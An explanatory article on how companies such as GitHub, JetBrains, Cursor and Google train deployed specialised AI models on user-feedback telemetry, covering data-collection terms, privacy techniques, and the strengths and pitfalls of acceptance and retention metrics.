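# How companies fine-tune deployed specialised AI models on product feedback

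## What a product-feedback loop is

A product-feedback loop is a cycle in which a company records how people use its deployed AI model, then uses those records to help train or select the next version. The model is usually specialised for one job in one product, such as completing lines of code in an editor or answering an online shop's customers. Makers of code editors have published the most about their loops, but advertising, customer-service and companion-chat companies run them too.

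A programmer using such an editor types the first letters of a function call, and the editor suggests the rest of the line in grey text after her cursor. It looks right, so she presses Tab to accept it. Half a minute later she sees that the arguments are in the wrong order, deletes the line and writes it herself. The editor logs what it suggested, that she accepted it, and how much of it she kept. The company combines her record with those of many other users and uses them in its next training run. The suggestions she sees after that may come from a model that her actions have very slightly shaped.

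How useful such a record is depends on small choices, such as when to check whether a suggestion was kept. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes the model behind Copilot's editor suggestions. Microsoft's engineers count how many accepted characters remain after 30 seconds and again after 5 minutes. If a programmer deletes an accepted line after 35 seconds, it counts as kept at the first check and as lost at the second.

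### Record, score, train, test, release

The loop has five stages. The recording is done by the harness, the software around the model that determines what code the model sees, which tools it can call, when it runs and how its output appears on the screen. The harness keeps telemetry, an automatic log of what the product showed and what the user then did. The next stage receives this log, which lists events but not the reasons for them. If a user dismissed a suggestion, the suggested code may have been wrong, or it may have been right but arrived while the user was thinking about something else.

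Scoring turns each event into a number that a training program can use. The simplest score is 1 for an accepted suggestion and 0 for a dismissed one. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Versions of the weights saved during training are called checkpoints, and Microsoft's engineers examined one for every 100 training steps.

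The company first tests these checkpoints on fixed sets of problems, which eliminates most of them, and its own staff try out some of the rest. The checkpoints that remain go into an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old version or the new one and compares the results. Sometimes no checkpoint is good enough to release. In a 2025 post for GitHub, Kevin Merchant and Yu Hu describe testing nearly thirty candidates over one summer and finding none strong enough to replace the model already in use.

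The company then releases the winning model, and users' reactions to it become the next batch of records. These differ from the earlier records because the new model makes different suggestions, and a log only contains reactions to suggestions made by the model in use at the time.

### How training uses the scores

All of these models start from a base model, a network that has already learnt to predict text or code from a very large corpus. *Mellum* (Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues, 2025) describes how JetBrains, a maker of code editors, trained a base model for code completion from scratch on 4 trillion tokens (word fragments) of mostly code, using 256 graphics processors for about 14 days. Fine-tuning is the shorter training that then fits the base model to its job, and it takes three main forms.

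Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on inputs paired with desired outputs, making those outputs more probable. JetBrains took source files, cut out a meaningful piece such as the body of a loop, and trained Mellum to fill the gap. The base model averaged about 16 lines per suggestion. After SFT it produced 7 or 8, because it had learnt where to stop.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of outputs for the same input, raising the probability of the preferred output relative to the other. After SFT, Mellum still sometimes filled an empty function with a stub that only raises a "not implemented" error, which is valid code but useless. So JetBrains sampled several completions for each gap, had a language model score them, and trained Mellum on pairs of better and worse completions.

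In reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns from its own outputs instead of from example answers. Each output gets a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. The reward often comes from a grader, a program or language model that scores outputs. For instance, in the first phase of training the current Copilot model, the model made eight attempts at each task, and the grader marked each attempt 0 or 1. The update compared each mark with a baseline computed from the attempts at the same task, so a pass on a task the model usually failed counted for more than a pass on an easy one. Merchant and Hu give two reasons for adding RL to SFT: examples of good edits can't explicitly teach a model what makes an edit bad, and RL can use code for which nobody knows the right next edit.

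Those eight attempts are on-policy data, meaning outputs from the same version of the model that is being trained. User records stop being on-policy as soon as the company releases another version, because they come from the previous one. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues warn in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that training on these older records makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Their company, Cursor, makes a code editor and its own coding model, Composer, and keeps the data fresh by releasing a new checkpoint as often as every five hours.

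When a company says it trains on user feedback, it may mean several things. Cursor converts users' responses into the reward itself. Microsoft's engineers used recorded acceptances and dismissals to adjust the instructions of a language-model grader, which then supplied the reward. JetBrains trained Mellum on preferences from a language model and used user telemetry to measure how well the deployed model performed. User responses therefore affect the model's weights directly at Cursor and more weakly, through the grader, at Microsoft. At JetBrains, they can at most influence which model the company keeps.

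### What static data and paid labellers miss

The older way to specialise a model is to train it on a fixed dataset. GitHub first trained its next-edit model, which predicts the change a programmer will make next, on internal pull requests, the sets of finished edits that programmers submit for review. The resulting model tended not to edit unfinished code, often suggested nothing, and performed worse than an ordinary language model without the training.

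Merchant and Hu attribute the failure to what pull requests leave out. A pull request contains the final state of the code but not the intermediate steps or their order. It also omits abandoned attempts and nearly all the moments when the model should have suggested nothing. GitHub then recorded volunteers inside the company as they edited code, and SFT on those sessions produced the first model to beat the ordinary ones. A smaller, carefully chosen set of sessions worked better than a larger, less curated one. The volunteers weren't customers, and their sessions weren't yet a product-feedback loop, but the comparison is good evidence that records of work in progress contain information that finished work lacks.

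Companies also pay people to judge outputs. A labeller typically sees two answers side by side and picks one by following written instructions. He doesn't know what the programmer was about to do next, and he doesn't see whether the code later breaks. Simulated environments have a similar gap because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, it is much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it.

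The labeller's one advantage is that he can spend ten minutes on a single line, and his employer can tell him to run the code and check the result. Users have work to finish, and nobody has asked them to grade anything. This is one reason companies with a feedback loop still use human labels too. One of Microsoft's offline tests replays recorded editing sessions and compares the model's suggestions with references that people have marked as bad, acceptable or good.

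### Why firms train their own models

A company could skip most of this by renting a general model from one of the large laboratories. But GitHub found no suitable model for suggestions that appear while someone types, because large models were accurate but too slow, and the faster small ones gave poor suggestions.

JetBrains had further reasons not to rely on someone else's model. Many models with publicly downloadable weights have licences that restrict commercial use or redistribution. Chat models are expensive to serve and respond slowly, whereas JetBrains wanted 90% of requests answered within half a second. They also tend to lack abilities that a code editor needs, such as taking account of the code below the cursor. And a company that uses another company's model can't control when it changes or what went into it.

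OpenAI, for example, planned to end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November 2026 and granted a temporary extension only that day, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

Specialising produced a better model on JetBrains' own benchmark, which measures the share of a suggestion's lines that match the original programmer's code before the first mismatch. Mellum's base model scored 0.48, SFT raised this to 0.63 and DPO to 0.69. The best rival in the comparison, DeepSeek-Coder with 5.7 billion parameters (weights), scored 0.62. In the Qwen-2.5-Coder family of general code models, the 7-billion-parameter version scored lower than the 1.5-billion one, 0.19 against 0.29. Pavlichenko and colleagues suspect this is because larger models write longer suggestions that run past the end of the block.

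The benchmark may favour Mellum because JetBrains built it with the same tool that prepared Mellum's training examples. On public tests of filling gaps in code, the finished Mellum trailed several of the same rivals. The training made Mellum fit one product closely, as JetBrains intended, rather than making it better at programming in general.

### From 4 billion parameters to a trillion

Mellum has 4 billion parameters, small enough to serve hundreds of thousands of users at a tolerable cost. JetBrains also ships completion models about 40 times smaller that run on the user's computer.

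Composer, at the other end, is an agent, a model that edits files and runs commands over many steps, and its users will wait minutes for a result. A model specialised for a job can still be large. DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which about 32 billion are active for any one token. Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, whose weights Moonshot had published, trained it further on code, and then applied RL inside a simulated copy of Cursor's own harness.

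The reasons for building it, though, are the usual ones of speed and cost. Composer 2.5 scored 63 on an index of coding tasks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67 at its highest setting in Anthropic's own harness. The average task cost $0.44 with Composer in its fast mode and $4.14 with Opus. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two laboratories whose models beat Composer on that index, have since released stronger ones.

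Composer 2.5 is still the current version and the only Composer in Cursor's *Available models*, which now lists a more general model, Grok 4.7, for the hardest tasks. Cursor has said it isn't retiring Composer and recommends it for everyday coding. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November, keeping the agent harness.

Copilot's suggestions come from a model that Microsoft described in November 2026. It completes code at the cursor, edits nearby lines, and proposes changes elsewhere in the file or in another file, which used to take three separate models. With those models, a single suggestion could require four model calls in a row, a serious problem when the programmer is still typing.

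### Acceptance and correctness

Whatever their size, models trained in such a loop depend on a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what the company wants. Acceptance is very easy to measure because the editor logs a keypress. Correctness is harder, because somebody has to run the code, test it or read it carefully, and some faults surface only months later, in a part of the program that nobody connects with the suggestion. Microsoft's engineers suspected a mild gap between the two in their own product, where developers might accept a promising but incomplete suggestion and then rewrite or remove it. Developers may also dismiss a correct edit because they don't want it at that moment, and the dismissal then provides information that no test of the code could. Training on acceptance makes a model better at getting accepted, but this improves its work only as far as users notice what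 is wrong, since a mistake they miss earns the same score as good code.

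## Whose usage is recorded, and on what terms

Users differ in which mistakes they notice, so a model trained on which suggestions users accept takes on the standards of the people whose choices the company recorded. A student with a weekend project may keep a password written directly into the code, while a bank's programmer would delete it. Whose choices enter the training data depends largely on each user's type of licence and one privacy setting.

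### What a coding assistant can record

A full record of one suggestion contains the prompt, the code around the cursor, the suggestion, what the user did with it and how they later edited it. GitHub also lists file names, the structure of the repository (a project's files and their history), the comments programmers write, how they move between files and their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. JetBrains' editors can also collect commands typed in the terminal, according to the company's *Product Data Collection and Usage Notice* (2026).

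The text is more sensitive than the keypress, which reveals very little on its own. Code may be most of what a software company owns, and settings files often hold passwords and API keys, the strings that give a program access to a private or paid service. But a code-writing model needs to learn from that text. JetBrains separates the two kinds of data. Its "behavioral data" contains no source code, and the company uses it to train only models that control features, for example by determining when a feature switches on automatically. To train models that write code, it collects "detailed code-related data", which includes the full text of exchanges with language models.

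Refusing to let a company train on data may also not stop the company from collecting it. In July 2026 a security researcher examined Grok Build, then a separate coding assistant from SpaceX's AI division (Cursor later took the name). In one test it uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). The researcher had planted a test key in a settings file and found it unmasked in the upload, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Илон Маск пообещал удалить все данные пользователей после скандала с утечкой кода* (2026). Turning off the "Improve the model" switch did not stop the uploads, because the switch controlled only whether the company could train on the code. The uploads stopped after the company changed a setting on its servers, and Elon Musk promised to delete everything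 collected so far. Nobody has shown that the company misused the code.

### The terms at three companies

The table summarises the current terms for training on code and prompts. Its sources are GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), Cursor's *Privacy and data* and *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, and the JetBrains notice.

| | GitHub Copilot | Cursor | JetBrains editors |
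|---|---|---|---|
| Default | On for Free, Pro and Pro+ plans | Individuals choose; off for teams | On for free non-commercial licences, off for others |
| How to refuse | Turn off AI model training under "Privacy" in Copilot's settings | Turn on Privacy Mode in the general settings | Turn off detailed collection under "Data Sharing", on each machine |
| Business customers | No training on Business or Enterprise data | Privacy Mode on by default; administrators can lock it | Off unless an administrator allows it |
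| Date | In force since 24 April 2026 | Data-use page updated 15 July 2026 | Notice updated 7 July 2026 |

GitHub and JetBrains don't ask first when they turn data sharing on by default for users. Both rely on "legitimate interest", a ground in European data-protection law that lets a company process personal data without consent unless the person's rights outweigh the company's reasons. New Cursor users choose whether to allow training while creating an account, but the writer of a guide from DeleteMe, a privacy company, allowed it by accident.

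GitHub may train on code that Copilot reads from a private repository while its owner is working there, unless the owner has opted out. The company doesn't train on private repositories "at rest", meaning the stored files.

Opting out doesn't undo earlier training. GitHub stops collecting data from the moment a user opts out. JetBrains keeps detailed records for a year and can keep training on them until they expire. JetBrains (2025) tells users that it may also keep using a model after deleting the data that trained it. Programmers with a non-commercial licence must opt out again on each new computer, because JetBrains doesn't link the setting to their accounts.

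The terms can also change after someone has agreed to them. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks policy documents, compared the June and July versions of Cursor's data-use page and found that Cursor had removed a passage about sharing prompts with model providers and a footnote exempting accounts created before 15 October 2025. Cursor had also added SpaceXAI to the providers whose retention policies users should check. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor a month later. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* dates a possible problem to the weeks before the August launch of Grok Bot, a personal agent Cursor was developing for SpaceX, but an investigation isn't proof of a leak. Privacy Mode in the editor wouldn't establish how Grok Bot handles its users' data, since Cursor describes Grok Bot as a separate product with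 its own data flows.

### Who is missing from the data

These terms protect business customers, and they also keep most of those customers out of the training data. Suppose that 80% of a company's training records come from hobby projects and 20% from corporate ones, while 60% of its paying use is corporate and the other 40% resembles hobby work. The company has to choose between two checkpoints with these invented acceptance rates:

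| | Hobby projects | Corporate projects | Average over training records | Average over paying use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 40% | 20% | 36% | 28% |
| Checkpoint B | 34% | 30% | 33.2% | 31.6% |

A scores almost three points higher than B in the records, but B would serve the paying customers better by more than three points. Training also pushes the model towards what hobbyists accept, because four out of five examples reward it.

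The company could correct the proportions by weighting the records, counting each corporate record three times (0.6 ÷ 0.2) and each hobby record half a time (0.4 ÷ 0.8). But the few corporate records would then carry most of the weight, and any oddity in them would count three times. Statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. For 100 records it is 100² ÷ (20 × 9 + 80 × 0.25), or 50, so the weighted data is only as informative as 50 equally weighted records. Weighting cannot help if the company has no corporate records.

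Weighting also assumes that the corporate records a company has collected resemble the missing ones. A small web agency that agrees to share its code probably writes different software from a hospital supplier whose lawyers refuse.

In *Better AI Depends on Better Data* (2025), JetBrains argues that models fail professionals because public training data doesn't reflect professional work. Yet by default it records only users with free licences for education, hobbies and open-source projects. To fill the gap, it has offered a limited number of companies free subscriptions in exchange for their data, and it had already begun collecting data from its own staff.

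GitHub also started with people close to the company. It recorded volunteers' editing sessions and trained on Copilot interactions from employees of Microsoft, its parent company. It reports that training on the employees' interactions raised acceptance rates in several programming languages. This is some evidence that the sampling problem is manageable, since Microsoft's staff write corporate code and much of what makes a good suggestion is the same everywhere. But they all work for one company, and GitHub gives no separate figures for business customers. None of the three companies gives an opt-out rate in its terms, so outsiders can't work out how skewed the data is.

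### Learning without collecting readable text

The privacy problem is harder for Gboard, Google's Android keyboard, because the useful training text is people's private messages. Google responded with federated learning, which in its original form trains the model on users' own phones. The server sends the current model to several thousand phones, and each one trains it briefly on text typed there and sends back only the resulting changes to the weights. The server averages these changes into a new model and starts another round with other phones.

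A change to the weights can still carry traces of the text that produced it, and a trained model can sometimes repeat an unusual phrase it has seen. Google therefore adds differential privacy. The training program caps how much any one phone can alter the combined update, then adds enough random noise to hide a change of that size. Training would have been almost as likely to produce the same model without any one phone, so nobody can infer much about that phone's owner from the model. The method limits what the model can reveal but doesn't reduce it to zero.

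Google states the limit as ρ (rho), and a smaller ρ means stronger privacy. For a single noisy sum, the simplest case, ρ = Δ² ÷ (2σ²), where Δ is the most that one phone can change the sum and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Doubling the noise cuts ρ to a quarter but makes the model harder to train. Shrinking Δ is a better trade-off, for instance by letting each phone take part in fewer rounds.

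Google's first production model with a formal differential privacy guarantee predicted the next word for Spanish-language users and had a ρ of 0.81, according to Google Research's *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022). *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that by July 2025 every Gboard language model trained on user data had such a guarantee. It also describes reducing the need for user data by having a large language model invent phone-like conversations for early training. Using these conversations improved next-word accuracy by 22.8% relative to early training on web text, but private training on real typing still improved the model significantly, and Google considered it critical before launch.

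The newest figures come from *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which compared a new English model for Google's keyboard with the one in production, on 3.5 million devices each. The new model gave users more privacy, with a ρ of 0.215 against 0.641, and took three weeks to train instead of two months. Users typed at about the same speed with both models and corrected the keyboard about as often.

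Part of the gain came from fixing a sampling problem unrelated to consent. In the old system, a phone could train only when it was charging, was on wifi and had enough battery, so phones that met these conditions often, or at unpopular hours, were more likely to be chosen. Over 38 days of training a Japanese model, Google's servers recorded 35.5 million available phones and used data from 8.5 million. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received one but never finished it. The new system gathered 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them equally.

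Google's new system no longer keeps training data on the phone, the feature that made federated learning famous. Phones now upload the data in encrypted form, and the training happens on Google's servers. The decryption keys go only to programs that Google has already published in a public log. Those programs run inside trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that even the server's operator isn't supposed to be able to look into. Because the training program has access to all the uploads, it can space out each phone's contributions. For an English model trained over 5,000 rounds, no phone took part more than three times, while the old schedule allowed eight. For the same privacy guarantee (ρ = 0.232), the new system needed a noise setting of 5.16, and the old one would have needed 9.54.

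Daly and colleagues still call this federated learning, under a broader definition based on the user's control over the data. Outsiders can now check which programs may read the data, but users now have to trust the processor's defences. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current defences have known weaknesses.

It is uncertain whether any of this would work for a code editor. The largest model Google has trained on the new system has 10 million parameters, while Mellum has 4 billion. GitHub's and JetBrains's terms describe more ordinary protections, such as filters for sensitive data and the removal of identifying details. Filters can miss a secret that nobody thought to look for. Differential privacy limits the influence of everything a person typed, which includes such secrets but also useful code. If only a handful of programmers use an internal library, the noise it adds will tend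 to drown out their code, and the model won't learn the library.

### A model for one organisation

Some companies want a model trained on their internal details. In 2024 GitHub opened a trial that let customers on its Enterprise plan have custom Copilot models trained on their own repositories. Customers could also let GitHub collect their developers' prompts and Copilot's responses for further training.

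GitHub used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of additional ones. This makes it affordable to keep a separate version for each customer. By GitHub's account, it copied the customer's code and usage records to a temporary training store and held some back for testing. If the custom model beat the standard one on the held-back code, GitHub deployed it. It then deleted the temporary copy. Each retraining started from GitHub's latest suitable base model.

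For such a customer, the sampling problem mostly disappears because the people in the training data are also the people who will use the model. But a small firm may not have enough data, and its model will learn the firm's bad habits along with its good ones.

Ownership is less clear than GitHub's promises suggest. The company assured customers that their data remained theirs, that it would never use the data to train another customer's model, and that the custom model would stay private, but these assurances don't give customers the weights. Even if GitHub handed over the additional weights, they would be useless without the base model they modify, so a customer that left would keep its code but lose what the model had learnt from it. Similarly, GitHub claims no ownership of individual Copilot users' prompts or suggestions, but users who don't opt out grant it a licence to train on both.

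Employees may have little say over the data their work produces. When an employer supplies the account, GitHub treats the employer as the controller of most of the personal data, and the employer can access details of how the employee uses the service. A company can also turn on detailed collection for all its staff by signing a contract with JetBrains, and individual employees then cannot turn it off.

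Jackson and colleagues at Cursor are also exploring versions of Composer for organisations whose code differs from the usual. They argue that training on live use suits this because the reward comes from the people the model is for. Those organisations would first have to agree to this training, since Cursor turns Privacy Mode on for teams by default.

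## Acceptance, retention and other measures of use

How a company scores its users' records affects which model looks best. One model may lead on the share of suggestions that users accept while another leads on the amount of code they keep. None of the common measures includes a check that the code works.

### From opportunity to kept code

The log of a code completer starts with opportunities, the moments when the editor's rules allow a suggestion, for example because the cursor isn't in the middle of a word. The editor shows a suggestion at some of these moments, and the user accepts some of the suggestions and keeps some of those she accepts. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, counted each step for 2,047 early users of GitHub Copilot over four weeks. The average user had 13,085 opportunities, saw 1,872 suggestions and accepted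 504. Of those 504, 329 were unchanged after 30 seconds and 241 after ten minutes.

Most measures of use are ratios or totals of such counts.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Shown rate | Suggestions shown ÷ opportunities |
| Acceptance rate | Suggestions accepted ÷ suggestions shown |
| Dismissals | Suggestions the user explicitly rejects, per user or ÷ suggestions shown |
| Ignored suggestions | Shown − accepted − dismissed, per user |
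| Persistence rate | Accepted suggestions unchanged after a set time ÷ suggestions accepted |
| Accepted and retained characters (ARC) | Accepted characters still in place after 30 seconds or 5 minutes, per user |
| Recurring engagement | Users who accept a suggestion on at least two different days ÷ all users |
| Ratio of completed code | Characters inserted by completion ÷ all characters written |
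| Characters per opportunity | Shown rate × acceptance rate × average characters per accepted suggestion |
| Persisting agent edits | Agent edits that stay in the codebase ÷ agent edits made |
| Dissatisfied follow-ups | Agent responses that draw a dissatisfied message ÷ all agent responses |

Small changes to a measure's definition can change the result substantially. In the Copilot data, 48% of accepted suggestions were unchanged after ten minutes. Including suggestions with up to about a third of their text edited raises the figure to 76%.

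*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* mostly uses counts per user where other companies use rates. Showing fewer suggestions can raise a product's acceptance rate, but not the number of suggestions accepted per user. Interrupting people more often might raise that number, though. Microsoft's engineers also cap each user's ARC at 35,000 characters because a few people who accept very large blocks of code could otherwise shift the average.

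Developers may dismiss a suggestion or ignore it, and the two responses provide different information. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026), from JetBrains, counts a suggestion as cancelled if the developer presses Escape, clicks the mouse or moves the cursor. It leaves out suggestions that the developer types past, because an explicit cancellation is more likely to mean that the suggestion was annoying. A developer who keeps typing may have found the suggestion wrong or may never have read it.

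Users rarely dismiss suggestions explicitly. With the pair of models that preceded Copilot's current one, they dismissed 2.4% of the suggestions shown as grey text and 6.9% of those shown in other forms. Published acceptance rates are mostly around 30%, so users probably ignore most suggestions.

### Why companies adopted the acceptance rate

Companies sell these tools as a way to make programmers more productive, but productivity is hard to measure directly. Ziegler and colleagues, who worked at GitHub, looked for a proxy for it in the usage logs. They emailed a survey to 17,420 users of Copilot's free preview and matched 2,047 replies to the users' records. Respondents rated twelve statements from 1 to 5, including one about finishing tasks faster with Copilot. The researchers averaged each person's ratings into a productivity score and correlated it with dozens of measures of use.

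The acceptance rate had the strongest correlation with how productive people felt, at 0.24. The correlation was 0.16 for accepted characters per hour and 0.01 for the total number of suggestions shown. For the persistence rate, it was 0.06 after 30 seconds and zero after ten minutes. When the researchers counted only suggestions that users had accepted and left unchanged for ten minutes, as a share of all suggestions shown, the correlation was 0.17, which is weaker than for the acceptance rate alone.

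This surprised Ziegler and colleagues, since a suggestion that the user accepts and then deletes wastes her time twice. They concluded that a rough draft she can edit may be more useful to her than a perfect but obvious line that saves a few keystrokes. *The Golden Metrics*, by the coding assistant company Codeium (since renamed Windsurf), gives a different explanation. It says that people get a small burst of pleasure from pressing Tab to accept a suggestion, and the more often they press it, the more useful they think the tool is. The survey can't separate the two explanations, because it measured how productive people felt and didn't time their work. Ziegler and colleagues mention an experiment with 25 programmers who liked Copilot but finished their tasks no faster with it.

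The correlation is also weak. The acceptance rate accounts for about 6% (0.24²) of the variation in the score. Ziegler and colleagues recommended the acceptance rate for coarse monitoring and for comparing small changes to one model, but warned against using it as the only measure of quality.

Acceptance rate is a poor way to compare products, because it depends on much besides the model. Copilot users in the United States accepted 21.2% of suggestions during working hours and 23.5% at weekends, although the model was the same. JetBrains reported an acceptance rate of about 38% for Python in *Full Line Code Completion* (2024), against about 30% for Copilot, but its tool completed one line at a time, while Copilot's figure included longer suggestions.

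Acceptance rate is still a popular measure. Zed's *We Rebuilt Zeta from the Training Data Up* reports that the second version of the editor's prediction model has a 30% better acceptance rate than the first.

### Two models over 1,000 opportunities

In this example with invented numbers, a company tests two models, giving each 1,000 opportunities to make a suggestion. Model A makes few, short suggestions, while Model B makes longer ones more often.

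| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 300 | 500 |
| Suggestions accepted | 120 | 150 |
| Acceptance rate | 40% | 30% |
| Characters per accepted suggestion | 15 | 40 |
| Characters accepted | 1,800 | 6,000 |
| Share of characters retained | 90% | 70% |
| Characters retained | 1,620 | 4,200 |
| Suggestions not accepted | 180 | 350 |

A has the higher acceptance rate, but users keep more text from B. B also produces almost twice as many unaccepted suggestions, and its users delete 1,800 of the characters they accepted, ten times as many as A's users do.

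Which model is better depends on how much time an unwanted suggestion wastes. B leaves 2,580 more characters in place than A but makes 170 more suggestions that aren't accepted, so it gains about 15 characters for each extra unaccepted suggestion. Someone who types 200 characters a minute needs about four and a half seconds to type 15 characters. If an unwanted suggestion delays her by less than that, B saves her time, not counting the time she spends deleting. Glancing at grey text may take a second, but losing her train of thought may delay her by several minutes, and the log doesn't record which happened.

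People also differ in how much interruption they will tolerate. Windsurf built a new completion model that wrote on average 54% more characters per prediction at the same acceptance rate, but its customers disagreed about which model was better, so it added a setting that lets each user choose how aggressive the suggestions are. Similarly, some developers found GitHub's next-edit model too eager, while others wanted suggestions immediately and continuously.

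### Three releases of Copilot's next-edit model

GitHub published results for three releases of that next-edit model in 2025, and they show a choice similar to the one between A and B. Each row compares a new model with the one then in use. The last column comes from multiplying the first two and was not published by GitHub.

| Release | Shown rate | Acceptance rate | Hide rate | Implied accepted suggestions per opportunity |
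|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +29.7% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0.0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4.5% |

Multiplying the shown rate (suggestions shown per opportunity) by the acceptance rate (acceptances per suggestion shown) gives acceptances per opportunity. For November, 0.755 × 1.265 = 0.955, so acceptances per opportunity fell by 4.5%. This assumes that both rates cover the same suggestions and that GitHub calculated each from overall totals. If GitHub averaged each user's own rate instead, the product is only an approximation.

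The acceptance rate gives November the largest improvement and April the smallest. Accepted suggestions per opportunity give exactly the reverse order.

The May model is the clearest example of a more restrained model succeeding. Developers had told GitHub they were seeing too many suggestions, and the new model showed them almost a fifth fewer without reducing the number they accepted. If the hide rate is also a share of suggestions shown, the number that users hid per opportunity fell by about 35%. The acceptance rate rose because the suggestions the model stopped making were, on balance, ones developers would not have accepted.

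The November results are harder to judge. Hidden suggestions fell by about 44% by the same calculation, but users may also have accepted about 4.5% fewer suggestions. GitHub gave no margins of error, and the 4.5% drop could easily be noise. When Microsoft tested the current Copilot model a year later, the margin of error on accepted suggestions was ±7.4 percentage points. Even if the drop was real, many developers would probably give up one useful suggestion in twenty to avoid nearly half of those they hide. The table also doesn't report the length of suggestions, so the amount of accepted code could have risen or fallen.

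### Why acceptance favours short suggestions

A longer suggestion is more likely to contain an error. If each line is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, and users accept only fully correct suggestions, they will accept 90% of one-line suggestions but only 48% of seven-line ones (0.9⁷). The drop is probably less steep in practice, because errors in real code aren't independent and users do accept some flawed suggestions. But a model that stops after its first line will still tend to have a higher acceptance rate than one that writes more.

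A company can raise its acceptance rate without changing the code that the model writes. Ziegler and colleagues describe cutting each suggestion in half and showing the halves one after the other. If users accept three suggestions out of ten, the rate is 30%. After the cut, the three acceptances become six, but the seven rejections stay at seven because a user who rejects the first half never sees the second. The rate rises to 6 out of 13, or 46%, although the programmer gets the same code and has to press Tab twice as often to accept it.

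Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested whether real acceptance data contains this bias in *When to Show a Suggestion?*. They had records of 168,807 suggestions that Copilot showed to 535 programmers at Microsoft, which they used mainly to predict when Copilot should withhold a suggestion. To test for the bias, they trained a simpler model to predict acceptance using only numerical summaries of the surrounding code and the suggestion.

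The researchers applied the predictor to HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, each with a description and a correct solution. The median solution was seven lines long. They cut each solution off after every token, producing candidates that ranged from the first token alone to the complete answer. Every candidate was correct as far as it went. They then checked which candidate the predictor rated most likely to be accepted.

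The predictor's ratings did not favour any length when the context was only the problem's description. The bias toward short candidates appeared once the context included one to three lines of the solution, as it would for a programmer who had already started writing. The top-rated candidate then came from the shortest fifth of the solution for more than 60 of the 164 problems, compared with about 33 expected from an even spread, and it was a single token for at least 40 problems.

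The evidence is suggestive rather than strong. The predictor had learnt only from Copilot's own suggestions, so it may reflect a pattern in those suggestions rather than programmers' preferences. Mozannar and colleagues add that the numerical summaries may also have introduced bias. No programmer saw the shortened suggestions, and the researchers didn't train a code-writing model on the ratings. The experiment therefore shows what kind of suggestion would have earned such a model a high score, but not what the model would have learnt.

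GitHub had come to a similar view from experience. According to its *The road to better completions*, the company built the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could wrongly favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub describes this as a risk and gives no figures for how short the suggestions had become, but the concern led it to add accepted and retained characters to its targets.

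### Counting characters

Splitting a suggestion in half doesn't raise ARC, because the two halves contain as many characters as the whole. ARC also excludes code that the user accepts but quickly deletes. It falls when a model withholds suggestions that users would have kept, a loss that the acceptance rate can't measure.

Users accepted and retained 20% more characters from the completion model that GitHub announced after the change than from its predecessor, and the acceptance rate was 12% higher. If both models showed the same number of suggestions, users kept about 7% more text per accepted suggestion (1.20 ÷ 1.12).

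Microsoft's work on the current Copilot model provides the best public example of a problem that acceptance counts didn't show. The engineers first tried using their new next-edit model without the separate completion model, and both accepted suggestions and 30-second ARC fell by about a fifth. They then trained it on many more completions, including examples rewritten to be longer and more complete. In the unchanged editor, the retrained model had about as many accepted suggestions as the older pair of models, but its ARC was 13% lower at 30 seconds and 12% lower at 5 minutes. A team that counted only acceptances might have released it. Microsoft released it only together with changes to the editor, which reduced the ARC shortfall to about 3%, too small to distinguish from chance.

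Codeium went further and put every step into one formula, characters per opportunity:

attempt rate × feedback rate × acceptance rate × tokens per acceptance × characters per token

The attempt rate is the share of opportunities at which the tool tries to make a suggestion, and the feedback rate is the share of those attempts that reach the screen before the user has moved on. Their product is the shown rate. The product of the last two factors is the length of an accepted suggestion. In the invented example, Model A has 0.3 × 0.4 × 15 = 1.8 characters per opportunity and Model B has 0.5 × 0.3 × 40 = 6.

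Codeium once used this formula to avoid a bad tradeoff. It trained a completion model with 60% more weights, and the new model's acceptance rate was several percentage points higher. But the larger model was slower, and so many suggestions arrived too late that characters per opportunity fell. Codeium had to speed up the model before it was an improvement overall.

Codeium also claims that nobody can game the measure, which is too strong. The formula doesn't account for deletions after acceptance, so Model B gets full credit for the 1,800 characters that its users delete. Longer suggestions also raise the score as long as acceptances don't fall in proportion.

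JetBrains' main measure was the ratio of completed code, the share of all characters written that came from completion. The company wanted to compare its editors with and without the new completion feature, and an editor without the feature has no suggestions to accept. The ratio can be calculated for both, because the editor's older, built-in completion also produces some of the characters.

The ratio and the acceptance rate can lead to different conclusions. Pavlichenko and colleagues report both for JetBrains' cloud completion, which uses a Mellum model, and for the much smaller models that run on users' computers.

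| Language | Completed code, local | Completed code, cloud | Acceptance rate, local | Acceptance rate, cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 25% | 39% | 26% | 34% |
| Java | 42% | 49% | 34% | 34% |
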